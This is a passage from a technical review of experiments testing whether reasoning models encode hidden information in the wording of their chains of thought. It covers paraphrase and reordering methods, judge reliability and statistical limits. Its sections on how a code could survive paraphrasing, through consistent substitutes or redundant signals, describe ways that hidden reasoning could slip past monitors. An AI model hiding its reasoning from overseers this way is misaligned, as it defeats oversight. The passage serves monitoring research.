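This check also raises false alarms. In an example from Napa and colleagues, a step says that 25 "is not 5 times 20", and the paraphrase says that 25 does not satisfy the requirement that the number be "five times 20". The meaning is intact, but a simple program reports a missing 5. Converting number words to digits solves this case. Comparing each number together with its unit and subject, step by step, also catches most of the errors in the previous paragraph, although a program needs fairly regular text to do so. Negations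 need a separate check, and a person should read any step where only one version contains "not", "no", "never" or "unless".

Researchers often use embeddings to compare meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

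A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction. A researcher might accept every paraphrase above, say, 0.95.

Such a threshold can accept a negation and reject a valid paraphrase. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes a long sentence about research grants for which changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most of the general-purpose embedding models also failed a simple example that contrasts a paraphrase with a negation.

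Embedding models are also poor at distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on telling texts apart by their numerical details, and their average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy was highest, at 0.62, for decimals such as 0.5 and 0.8, and was at chance for four-digit whole numbers. Embedding similarity can therefore detect that the rewriter returned an empty text or a solution to another problem, but it cannot show that a paraphrase kept the original's negations and numbers.

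A paraphrase that copies the original would pass all of these checks, so the researcher also needs to measure how much the wording changed. One measure is the share of two-word sequences in the paraphrase that also appear in the original, excluding equations.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts that mean the same should entail each other. If the original does not entail the paraphrase, the rewriter has added or changed something, and if the paraphrase does not entail the original, something is missing. For example, "The discounted pads cost £18" entails the paraphrase "The discounted pads cost less than £20", but the paraphrase does not entail the original because it leaves out the exact price.

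A model can be prompted to judge whether a paraphrase kept its meaning. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) has a judge compare two versions of a question. The criteria require first that each version entail the other, and they also require that both lead to the same correct answer. The same-answer criterion is sensible for questions but harmful for chains of thought, because a chain can lose half its steps and still lead to the same answer, and the experiment is supposed to measure whether the answer changes.

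Entailment is a stricter standard than many judges apply. One worked example in the judge prompt from *FactCorrector* (2026) rejects "She bought a car yesterday" as a paraphrase of "She bought a red car yesterday" because the colour is missing. Another accepts "A cat is lying on a mat" for "The cat is sleeping on the mat", although a cat lying down may be awake. A judge that follows the second example may be too lenient for a chain in which a later step depends on such a detail.

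Even two-way entailment is too weak a test for derivations if the judge compares whole chains, because each step of a sound calculation already follows from the earlier ones. For example, "The pens cost £6" and "The pens are half price" together entail that the pens now cost £3, so a paraphrase that omits the £3 still entails the original. But the tested model can no longer read that result. To catch such omissions, the judge has to compare matching steps and check that the paraphrase states each result. Entailment also doesn't apply to questions and doubts, which are neither true nor false, and it doesn't detect changes in the order of steps.

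Published error rates for two-way entailment on chains of thought seem to be lacking, so anyone who uses it has to measure its errors.

### Judges and human readers

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on how judges treat small changes of meaning. The researchers took passages of 1 to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and altered one sentence in each by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. Seven models then scored the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100.

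All seven models penalised negation most and the and/or swap least, but their scores differed widely. When the passage was a single sentence, the average score for its negation ranged from 18 to 52 across the models. Scores were higher when more unchanged text surrounded the altered sentence. When one sentence was negated in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. A pass mark of 90 would therefore accept almost all of these negations if GPT-5.6 Sol were the judge.

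GPT-5.6 Sol may still have noticed the "not", since it was asked to score overall similarity and at least 14 of the 15 sentences were identical. That was the wrong request for checking whether the meaning survived, but changing it helps only partly. Aksoy and colleagues gave Gemma 4 a stricter scale that reserved the top level for completely equivalent texts. The model's average score for negated pairs fell from 81 to 64, but it still placed 75% of the and/or swaps in the top level, most often with a score of 98. It gave more than 99% of identical pairs a score of 100, so it may have noticed the and/or swaps and considered them unimportant.

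One negated step in a chain of thought can change everything that follows, so the judge should compare short matching pieces of the original and the paraphrase, list every difference, and only then decide whether the two mean the same. Aksoy and colleagues did not test changed numbers, but a program is better than a judge at catching those.

Human readers can notice when a paraphrase drops a doubt or shifts the emphasis, even if nobody thought to mention such changes in a judge's prompt. But they are slow and overlook things. Aksoy and colleagues cite experiments in which listeners at first missed that an inanimate object had replaced the central character of a story. Comparing two texts side by side is easier than listening to a story, but attention still fades over long and nearly identical chains. Two people should read the same pairs independently, with the steps aligned. Neither should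 know which paraphrases changed the tested model's answer, because they would then look harder for damage in those paraphrases.

### What the GPT-5.1 audit supports

Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 paraphrases with their originals by hand. They also ran an audit in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received the problem, the original chain and the paraphrase, and judged whether the two chains contained logically equivalent reasoning steps. They drew 100 pairs at random from each of three subject areas. The intervals in the table are calculated from their results.

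| Subject | Judged equivalent | 95% interval | Highest damage rate in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 98 of 100 | 93% to 99% | 7% |
| Mathematics | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% | 14% |
| Logic | 92 of 100 | 85% to 96% | 15% |

The intervals allow for the luck of the draw, since another 100 pairs would have given a somewhat different count. For a share p among n pairs, the Wilson interval is

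[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95%. With p = 0.93 and n = 100, the centre is 0.914 and the half-width 0.052, which gives 0.862 to 0.966.

Suppose a model answers 7% fewer mathematics problems correctly after paraphrasing. The audit found damage in 7 of 100 pairs. In the worst case, the model would have answered all of those problems correctly with the original chain and answers none correctly with the damaged one, so accuracy falls by 7 percentage points even if the model doesn't rely on wording. At the lower end of the interval, damage could account for 14 points. These figures are upper limits, since many damaged chains will still lead to the right answer, especially because the models in this study could go on reasoning after the paraphrase. But a drop within these limits is not, by itself, evidence that wording matters.

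The difference between subjects is two failures against seven, which could be due to chance. Von Recum and colleagues read the failed pairs and give another plausible explanation for the higher figure for science, that its reasoning is more formulaic and therefore easier to reword.

Paraphrasing may also have damaged long chains much more than the averages show. The paraphrased portion ranged from the first tenth of a chain to the first nine tenths, and a longer text gives the rewriter more chances to lose something. A useful audit would report results by length.

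If none of n audited pairs is damaged, the upper 95% confidence limit on the damage rate is about 3/n. That limit is about 3% for 100 pairs and falls to 1% at roughly 300. To detect an effect of two or three percentage points, a researcher therefore has to audit several hundred pairs or check every paraphrase.

### Testing the judge with damaged paraphrases

The intervals above don't account for errors in GPT-5.1's verdicts. Von Recum and colleagues report no test of the equivalence judge against labelled examples, though they did test the classifier they used to find expressions of doubt. On 400 labelled sentences, that classifier found 99.5% of the doubtful ones and wrongly flagged 12% of the others.

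To test the judge, the researcher starts with paraphrases that two people have read and accepted, copies each one, and changes the meaning of the copy in exactly one place. The judge then receives the accepted and altered versions in random order, with the same prompt as in the real audit. According to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a reliable judge changes its verdict when an edit changes the meaning and keeps it when only the wording or layout differs.

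The table at the start of this section lists the kinds of damage to plant: a missing proposition, a changed number or unit, a lost link, two exchanged steps and a doubt turned into a statement. A lost or inserted negation should be added. *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) describes ready-made pairs that suggest other kinds, including Wikipedia passages with exchanged names, deleted details or words replaced by their opposites. It also draws on a collection in which sentences share most of their words whether or not they mean the same, so word overlap doesn't reveal which pairs match in meaning. Planted damage should be this subtle, because rejecting an obvious error such as "The pads cost a thousand pounds" shows very little about a judge's ability.

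The sound versions should also vary. Some should be heavily reworded, to test whether the judge mistakes new wording for new meaning, and some should be exact copies of the original. Aksoy and colleagues learned from such copies that one of their methods was useless. In that method, a model turned each text into a list of facts and a program compared the lists. Identical texts scored only 58 out of 100 on average because the model extracted different facts each time.

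Two rates come out of the test. The hit rate h is the share of damaged paraphrases that the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate a is the share of sound ones that it rejects. If d is the true share of damaged paraphrases in the study, the judge will reject a share

f = h d + a (1 − d), and so d = (f − a) / (h − a)

The true damage rate behind the mathematics result, f = 0.07, depends on the judge's error rates, which are invented here for illustration. If the judge catches 60% of the damaged paraphrases and wrongly rejects 1% of the sound ones, the true damage rate is about 10%. If it catches 90% and wrongly rejects 5%, the true rate is about 2%. An untested judge can therefore make the paraphrases look better or worse than they are.

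The researcher should calculate the hit rate separately for each kind of damage, because an average depends on how common each kind is in the test set. A judge may catch every inserted "not" but miss most dropped expressions of doubt. If the rewriter seldom inserts a "not" but often drops doubts, the average will greatly overstate how much of the real damage the judge catches. The researcher can read a sample of real paraphrases to see how often each kind of damage occurs, then weight the hit rates to match.

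The researcher then has to decide whether to retry rejected paraphrases or exclude them. Retrying until the judge accepts one tends to favour versions close to the original, so the test may change very little wording. Excluding them avoids this, but paraphrases of long and difficult chains will probably fail more often, and the model may depend most on its chain in these cases. A researcher who excludes questions also has to remove them from the unedited baseline, and should report results both with and without them.

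## What paraphrase experiments have found

In most paraphrase experiments, rewording a chain of thought has caused little or no loss of accuracy. The main exception is the study by von Recum and colleagues, in which six of nine reasoning models lost between 6 and 19 percentage points on mathematics problems. The details suggest that the paraphrases led the models to reason less cautiously afterwards, which is a less worrying explanation than encoded reasoning, which could also cause such a loss. Some of the experiments that found no loss aren't reassuring, because they used tasks on which accuracy had very little room to fall.

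### Short chains from a chat model of 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from eight sets. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question, which averaged four sentences each. They paraphrased the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on, and each time let the model finish the chain and choose an answer. On almost all the tasks, accuracy after the paraphrase closely matched accuracy after the original, almost regardless of how much of the chain they had paraphrased. They concluded that the gain from reasoning was unlikely to come from information held in the phrasing.

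How much this rules out depends on the size of that gain. The last column below shows roughly how often cutting the chain short changed the answer, averaged over the cut points.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Gain in points | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 15.3 | 44% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 1.0 | 26% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 3.8 | 12% |
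| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | −4.7 | 12% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 4.4 | 11% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 2.7 | 7% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 2.3 | 5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.8 | 2% |

The chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 points across the eight tasks. On ARC Easy, the gain was less than one point, so a paraphrase could have destroyed a code responsible for the entire gain and barely changed accuracy. On HellaSwag, the chain lowered accuracy, so a paraphrase that destroyed its effect should have raised it.

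On LogiQA, cutting the chain short changed about a quarter of the answers, yet the full chain raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected. Paraphrasing the chain could also change many answers with little effect on accuracy, and Lanham and colleagues would have missed this because they measured the effect of paraphrasing by accuracy.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from AQuA. The chain raised accuracy by 15 points there, and errors inserted into it changed more answers than on any other task, so the model was clearly using what the chain stated. A null result from paraphrasing under those conditions is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. But few people now worry about this kind of chain, because four sentences leave little room for a code and the model had not gone through the long training in problem solving that reasoning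 models receive.

### Training a model on 10,000 reworded chains

Reasoning models write much longer chains, and their developers reward them for correct answers, so they have more room and more incentive to develop a code. In 2025, researchers looked for one in an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They collected 10,000 chains in which it had correctly solved a mathematics problem and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them. They then trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the version before any reasoning training, on the paraphrases and another copy on the original chains. If the wording carried part of the reasoning, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse.

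It did almost equally well on MATH, a set of competition problems. Models trained to answer with an empty chain or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did badly. The problems therefore needed written reasoning, and extra tokens alone did not replace it. When the researchers repeated the comparison with four weaker base models, all four scored much lower, but the kind of chain again made little difference.

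They also deleted words at random from the training chains of one of the weaker models. Deleting 5% of the words lowered its accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it a lot. Accuracy fell by about the same amount with original and paraphrased chains. If the originals had contained a fragile code that the paraphrases lacked, accuracy should have fallen more with the originals.

An obvious objection to the main result is that a rewriter preserves any code in the wording if it always replaces the same phrase with the same substitute. In the shopping problem, a rewriter could turn every "cost" (the signal for an odd total) into "are priced at" and every "come to" (for an even one) into "add up to". Almost all the original wording would be gone, but the new phrases would still distinguish odd totals from even ones, and a model trained on the paraphrases could learn to use them.

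To guard against this, the researchers instructed the rewriter to use a standard style, so that different originals would take the same form. They also sampled its output at temperature 1, so that the same original could be rewritten in different ways. After reading the paraphrases, they said they would be very surprised if the rewriter had broken less than a fifth of the links between form and content.

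That guess gives a limit on how much a code could have contributed. Let E be the number of accuracy points that the code is worth, b the share of it that the rewriter breaks, and g the gap in accuracy between the model trained on originals and the model trained on paraphrases. If accuracy falls in proportion to the damage, then

g = b E, and so E = g / b

If b is at least 0.2, E is at most five times the gap. The researchers estimate this upper limit at about 7 points, compared with a gain of more than 50 points from reasoning.

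### How well the 7-point limit holds up

A limit of 7 points implies an observed gap of about 1.4. Each accuracy figure comes from 1,500 sampled answers. If we assume that both models scored around 80% and that the samples were independent, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.9 points, so the true gap could be as large as 4.3. The share b is also a guess, and a smaller b would raise the limit quickly.

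| Share of the code that the rewriter breaks | Limit with a gap of 1.4 points | Limit with a gap of 4.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 points | 21.5 points |
| 10% | 14 points | 43 points |
| 5% | 28 points | 86 points |

The 7-point figure is therefore too precise. The broader claim, that the wording did not encode most of the reasoning, is better supported. It would be false only if the rewriter broke less than about a tenth of the code, which seems unlikely given how much the published examples changed the layout and sentence structure.

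The assumption of proportional damage is harder to defend. Suppose a model repeats each signal in three places, and each copy independently has a 20% chance of being broken by the rewriter. All three copies break, and the signal disappears, only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). A code worth 50 points would then produce a gap of 0.4 points, too small to notice. There is no evidence that Claude did anything this elaborate, but the formula cannot rule it out.

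Whatever the value of b, the comparison is also limited because both scores come from newly trained copies of the base model, while the question was how the original Claude reasoned. If 10,000 examples were too few to teach the copies a code, the copy trained on originals would also have solved the problems in plain English, and the gap would be close to zero even if Claude had used a code. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary language is enough to do this kind of mathematics at nearly the same level. That makes a code less likely, because it would have added little, but it doesn't directly measure whether the original model had one.

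The researchers also had the rewriter paraphrase each chain in separate chunks. This made the style less consistent, so a code was less likely to survive. Accuracy was slightly lower than with whole-chain paraphrases. This could be because the chunking broke a code, or because the uneven style was harder to learn. The filtering also differed. In the main comparison, the researchers removed pairs whose paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original (about 10% of pairs), but they didn't do this for the chunked version. The result therefore doesn't settle the objection about consistent substitutes.

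### Nine models that continued from a paraphrase

Von Recum and colleagues interrupted chains of thought partway through, changed the text and let the same model continue reasoning, without any additional training. They tested nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters and kept only problems that all nine had solved, which left 600 in competition mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each chain at one of five points and sampled eight continuations.

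Paraphrasing was one of seven changes. Three of the others added a sound step by another model, a false step or a false mathematical fact. The remaining three replaced the last step with the start of an unrelated chain, a passage from Wikipedia or a version of the same step full of random characters. The models usually recovered from all seven changes, but paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached the right answer in 81.3% of its continuations when the researchers paraphrased the first tenth of the chain, compared with 98.8% when they added a false step a tenth of the way through.

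The seven conditions do not include an unedited baseline, which matters because of how the researchers chose the problems. A model that solves a problem only half the time may have solved it once by luck, and it will often fail on a second attempt even with its own chain intact. The closest substitute is the condition in which another model, the same one that wrote the paraphrases, added one sound step. This condition uses the same cut and sampling as the paraphrase condition. The table uses it as the comparison for the mathematics problems. The last column averages over all five cutting points.

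| Model | Correct after one added step (10% of the way in) | Correct after paraphrase of the first 10% | Difference in points | Difference when the paraphrase covers 90% | Change in chain length after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 79.1% | −6.0 | −1.7 | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 86.3% | −11.1 | −2.1 | −60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 77.9% | −15.4 | −3.0 | −61% |
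| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 81.3% | −17.7 | −2.9 | −62% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 83.2% | −15.6 | −2.5 | −35% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 80.4% | −18.9 | −5.3 | +238% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 91.9% | 91.3% | −0.6 | −2.3 | +331% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.1% | −0.3 | +0.2 | −44% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.5% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −22% |

Phi-4 gets about 8% of the problems wrong even after a harmless added step, so comparing its paraphrase score with 100% would count errors the model makes anyway as effects of the paraphrase. The drop for the first six models is too large to explain this way, so the missing baseline doesn't invalidate their results.

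The drop also varies so much between the nine models that an average would describe none of them well. The five R1-Distill models, which learned to reason by imitating chains from DeepSeek's R1, all lost accuracy, as did Nemotron. Phi-4, QwQ and EXAONE lost less than a point from the early paraphrase. The science problems show the same split: R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 79.8% to 55.5%, while none of those three lost much more than a point.

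### More rewording, smaller losses

Of the seven changes von Recum and colleagues tested, paraphrasing did the most consistent harm. But it was also the only one that changed the whole beginning of the chain, while the other six each affected a single step. Paraphrasing only the last step before the cut would have been a fairer comparison.

But the size of the change cannot be the whole explanation. In all six affected models, rewording the first 90% of the chain reduced accuracy much less than rewording the first 10%. If the harm came from destroying a code spread through the text, or from the rewriter's errors accumulating, one would expect the longer paraphrase to do more harm, because it rewords nine times as much text.

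Paraphrasing late in the chain has less effect partly because the model has less left to do, and the answer may already be in the text. If there was a code in the wording, the model could also have turned its signals into stated results by then. The pattern therefore doesn't rule out a code, but it fits better with an effect on the reasoning that comes after the paraphrase, since an early paraphrase has most of the chain left to influence.

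Two other results make loss of content an unlikely explanation. The GPT-5.1 audit found fewer damaged paraphrases in science than in mathematics, yet four of the six affected models lost more accuracy in science. The damaged paraphrases were also too few to account for a loss of 24 points.

### Doubt and the length of the chain

Von Recum and colleagues attribute the loss to a lack of doubt. In ordinary chains, their classifier marked 15.3% of sentences as doubting the earlier reasoning ("Wait, is that correct?"). The share was 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in the 20 sentences the models wrote after it. The paraphrase read like a textbook solution, and the models continued in that style. After the other changes, doubt rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences as the models identified and addressed the odd text.

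The rewriter probably did reduce expressed doubt, because the printed examples show it removing hesitation, but the size of the reduction is less certain. When the researchers tested the classifier, it wrongly marked 12% of confident sentences as doubtful. At that rate, even a completely confident text would score about 12%, yet the paraphrased chains scored 6.8% and 7.6%. The classifier's error rate must have been lower on those chains, perhaps because their sentences were tidier, so some of the apparent fall in doubt may be due to fewer false alarms.

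The researchers also say that paraphrasing shortens chains, and that this reflects reasoning that ends too early. Their figures support this for only some models. Chains became about 60% shorter in three of the nine models, but more than tripled in length in Nemotron and Phi-4, which raised the average change to a 28% increase. Phi-4's chains also grew by about 400% after one harmless added step, so their growth was not specific to paraphrasing. Nemotron's chains grew by only 9% after an added step but by 238% after a paraphrase, so paraphrasing did lengthen them, the opposite of the effect the researchers emphasise.

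Changes in length do not track changes in accuracy either. QwQ's chains became 44% shorter and its accuracy hardly changed, while Nemotron's became much longer and it lost more accuracy than any other model. The researchers say they removed the inserted part before comparing lengths. For a paraphrase, the inserted part is the entire beginning, which is half of the chain on average across the five cutting points. If they applied this rule literally, much of the shortening is an artefact of the measurement. The lengths are best left out of any argument about why accuracy fell.

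To test the effect of doubt more directly, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each change and repeated the logic problems. After a paraphrase of the first tenth of the chain, this raised the share of problems that the models got right in at least five of eight attempts by 3.0 points. After a paraphrase of the first nine tenths, the share rose by 0.2 points. The gain was much larger for chains interrupted by an unrelated topic (20.5 points at the early cut) and about the same for chains containing Wikipedia text (3.2 points). A prompt to reconsider therefore helps a little after a paraphrase, but nothing here suggests that it fixes a problem specific to paraphrases. One word may be too weak to help much when all the preceding text sounds certain.

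### Signs of foreign text inside the model

Von Recum and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it reads) from 600 ordinary chains and 600 paraphrased ones. The probe distinguished the two kinds with up to 99.6% accuracy, clearly better than for most of the other changes. The researchers take this as a hint that models prefer their own style of reasoning.

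That goes further than the evidence. The probe shows that the activations contain information about the style, as they must if the model processes the words at all. A classifier that saw only the text might do just as well, since a single rewriter wrote all 600 paraphrases and probably had recognisable habits. The result also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. In the experiments by Napa and colleagues, models that had to pick out the paraphrased step in a chain almost always failed, so a probe may find a difference that the model cannot report.

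A better test of whether a model needs its own wording is to have it continue another model's chain. Von Recum and colleagues did this from 30% of the way through the chain, after one of their changes. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was right in most of its attempts on 94.0% of problems when it continued its own chains and on 93.8% when it continued QwQ's. QwQ scored 99.3% with its own chains and 98.4% with those of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The two models' chains differ in both wording and content, yet swapping them lowered scores by less than one percentage point. R1-Distill-Llama-8B therefore does not seem to need its own phrasing, even though it did much worse with the paraphrases. The difference may be that QwQ's chains contain regular pauses to check the work and the paraphrases do not.

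### Rewording a single step

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, changed one step at a time and left the rest of the chain alone. They tested five open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, keeping only problems that a model nearly always failed without a chain. They deleted the step, replaced it with "Let me think..." and a row of dots, had Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase it, or kept its words but replaced the model's activations for them with an average from other contexts. They then forced the model to answer and checked whether the answer was still correct.

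In the vast majority of cases, none of the four changes had a meaningful effect. Nikankin and colleagues don't give rates for each change. They attribute the lack of effect to redundancy, since a model can usually recover the content of one step from the others.

Deleting the step also had no effect, so the answer did not depend on that step in any form. The paraphrase result therefore does not show that wording is unimportant. The experiment with school science questions had the same weakness, but here it applies to a single step. The chains in this study averaged between 68 and 191 steps, depending on the model and the problems, and most steps were dispensable.

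In the main part of the study, Nikankin and colleagues found the shortest opening section of each chain that was enough for the right answer, then removed steps from it until no more could be removed without losing that answer. For OLMo-3-7B on 500 problems from MATH, the opening section made up about 37% of a chain of 170 steps, and about 18% of that section was essential, or roughly 11 steps. A step chosen at random for paraphrasing will therefore be essential less than a tenth of the time.

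They also measured how far each change shifted the activations in later steps. Deleting a step or replacing it with filler generally shifted them more than paraphrasing it did, as one would expect if the models mainly used the content of the steps. But these shifts mostly didn't affect the answer.

The natural next experiment would paraphrase all the essential steps together and compare the result with deleting them. Nikankin and colleagues decided against replacing many steps at once because replacement introduces its own disturbances and requires a capable rewriter. They deleted steps instead, which avoids both problems but cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of content.

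### Why the studies disagree

The paraphrases differed in how they handled expressions of doubt. In one published example from the training experiment, Claude correctly works out that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then writes "Actually, hang on" and checks the calculation. The paraphrase replaces "Actually, hang on" with "This is wrong" and keeps the check. This is a bad paraphrase by the standards of the previous section, because it turns a doubt into a false statement, but it keeps the point where the model goes back over its work. The rewriter used by von Recum and colleagues tended to remove such points, and the models that continued from its text checked themselves less.

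The models in the two main studies also had different opportunities to adjust to paraphrases. A model trained on thousands of paraphrases learns to reason in their style, while a model without that training has to continue from text unlike what it learned to write. In the 2025 study, rewriting the chain during generation also lowered accuracy, but so did breaking it up without rewording it. The difference between the two studies' results may therefore be due more to unfamiliar text than to anything encoded in the wording.

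How a model was trained to reason probably matters as well. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B are Qwen models of the same size, but the early paraphrase lowered R1-Distill's score by 15.6 points and QwQ's by only 0.3. QwQ learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the R1-Distill models were trained only to imitate finished chains. A model trained only by imitation may more readily stop reasoning carefully when the text before it sounds confident. This is a guess from one pair of models, and von Recum and colleagues did not test it.

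If this explanation is right, the affected models do rely on the wording of their chains, in the sense that changing the wording changes their answers. But a person who reads "Wait, let me check that" understands what it does, so a monitor would miss nothing by reading for meaning. And if expressions of doubt count as content, as the previous section recommended, the paraphrases of von Recum and colleagues did not preserve the content, and the loss of accuracy is not evidence of reliance on wording. Repeating the experiment with a rewriter that has to keep every expression of doubt would test the explanation. If the loss disappeared, the removal of doubt would be the cause, but if it remained, encoded reasoning would deserve much closer study.

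None of these experiments put a model under strong pressure to develop a code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its chains with a generous length allowance, so there was little pressure to fit more into fewer words. A better test would compare models trained with and without the pressures Lanham and colleagues named, which were brevity and penalties for certain content. The models tested are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which need to be tested separately.

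## Producing a reordered chain

A researcher can reorder a chain without a rewriter, using a program that cuts the chain into steps and rejoins them in a different order. This keeps all of the model's words, but part of a chain's meaning lies in its order, so a random shuffle can damage that meaning as badly as a careless paraphrase. The damage depends largely on where the program cuts the chain and which order it uses.

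### Where to cut

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026), which describes a way to stop a model's reasoning early, lists the usual ways to divide a chain: splitting it at every sentence, at blank lines, or where the model is uncertain about its next token, or asking a model to mark the steps. Splitting at blank lines is the most popular. Chen and colleagues split at every line break, as does *CRoS*.

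Whether a shuffle moves sentences or whole lines determines which parts of the order it can disturb. Suppose a model writes "The pens cost £6. At half price they cost £3." on one line and does the same for the pads on the next. Shuffling sentences can put the £3 before the £6, while shuffling lines keeps each calculation in order. So even if shuffling lines changes no answers, the order within a line may still matter.

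*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compared two ways of splitting the same 100 chains into steps. Splitting at blank lines produced an average of 111.7 steps per chain, and splitting by sentence produced 182.3. With blank lines, 73% of steps did only one kind of work, such as deriving a result or checking one, compared with 89% with sentences. A step split at blank lines is therefore more likely to contain both a calculation and its check, which then move together when the steps are reordered.

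Automatic rules for splitting a chain into steps can fail badly on particular chains. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cuts at words such as "Therefore" and "However" and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. The five steps of the shopping problem contain none of these words and total 113 characters, so this rule would leave a single step and nothing to reorder. Cutting at blank lines also leaves a single step if a model uses only single line breaks, as *Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out. That paper cuts at a blank line only if a sentence has just ended, which works better for code and for algebra that runs over several lines.

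The unedited baseline has to go through the same program as the reordered chain. If the program replaces blank lines with single line breaks, for example, a baseline that hasn't gone through it would differ from the reordered chain in layout as well as order.

### What a step loses when it moves

Many steps make sense only after the step before them. Chen and colleagues print a chain about number bases that lists the divisors of 56 and continues on the next line with "Those > 16: 28,56." If that line moves, "those" refers to something else or to nothing. A later line, "Hence solutions as above", is false if the shuffle puts it at the top.

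Linking words cause similar trouble. "So the pads cost £18" is a sound conclusion after the £20 and the discount, but after "The pens cost £6" it states an inference that the model never made. "Then" can turn a list into a false sequence of events. Step numbers, by contrast, let the model restore the original order. In a small example in *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026), the shuffled text begins with step (3) and each sentence keeps its number. Those numbers may be there only for the reader, but a researcher should remove any that the model wrote from both the reordered chain and the baseline.

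Reordering causes a more serious problem when the chain contains a correction. Suppose the model writes "The discounted pads cost £16" and then "Wait, 10% off £20 is £18". If the shuffle puts the correction first, both sentences are intact, but £16 now appears to be the final price of the pads. A model that answers £19 has followed the changed content of the chain, so its mistake is weak evidence about whether it needs steps in a particular order.

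A shuffle can do this many times in a long chain. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped the structure of 1,260 chains and found that reasoning models stopped to check a recent step about 19 times per chain. Any of these checks can end up before the step it refers to, though not all of them find an error. Cutting the chain at blank lines makes this more likely. About 90% of uses of "Wait" on one set of mathematics problems came straight after a blank line, according to figures cited in *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026), so this cut usually separates a correction from its error. The researcher can join the two into one step or require the error to come first.

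Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) faced related difficulties in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, where they reordered the sentences of school word problems rather than the steps of a chain. They dropped problems whose order carried meaning, such as a series of events, kept the last sentence in place and allowed small edits to keep the grammar correct. For chains of thought, dropping every unsuitable case would remove most of the long ones, while editing only the reordered version would test paraphrasing along with reordering.

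A better solution is to make the steps self-contained before reordering them. For example, "Half of that is £3" becomes "Half of £6 is £3". The researcher uses the repaired text in both the original and the new order, so the wording is the same in both conditions. Comparing the repaired chain with the untouched one, both in the original order, shows whether the repair had an effect.

### The dependency graph

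In the shopping problem, each discounted price depends on a full price, and the total depends on both discounted prices. An arrow in the graph means the later step uses a result of the earlier one.

```
1 (pens £6)   →  3 (discounted pens £3)   ↘

5 (total £21)
2 (pads £20)  →  4 (discounted pads £18)  ↗
```

An order respects the dependencies if every arrow still runs from an earlier step to a later one, so step 5 has to come last. Among the other four, 1 must come before 3 and 2 must come before 4, but the pen steps and pad steps can interleave freely. There are six ways to choose which two of the four places hold the pen steps, so 6 of the 5! = 120 possible orders respect the graph. Two steps with no arrow between them cannot always be swapped. For example, no arrow runs from 1 to 5, but 1 must still come before 5 because 3 depends on 1 and 5 depends on 3.

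Listing all the orders is impractical for long chains, so the usual method is topological sorting, in which a program repeatedly picks a step whose prerequisites are already in place. If it picks at random each time, the resulting order always respects the dependencies, but some orders come up more often than others. In the shopping problem, the program would produce 2, 4, 1, 3, 5 a quarter of the time and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 an eighth of the time.

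He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, used topological sorting to create training data from solutions to logic problems. They also defined a Topological Freedom Index, which is the share of all possible orders that respect the dependencies:

TFI = number of dependency-respecting orders / t!

Here t is the number of steps. The shopping problem has an index of 6/120 = 0.05. A low value means a random shuffle will almost certainly break something. The index tends to fall as chains get longer, so it is a poor way to compare chains of different lengths.

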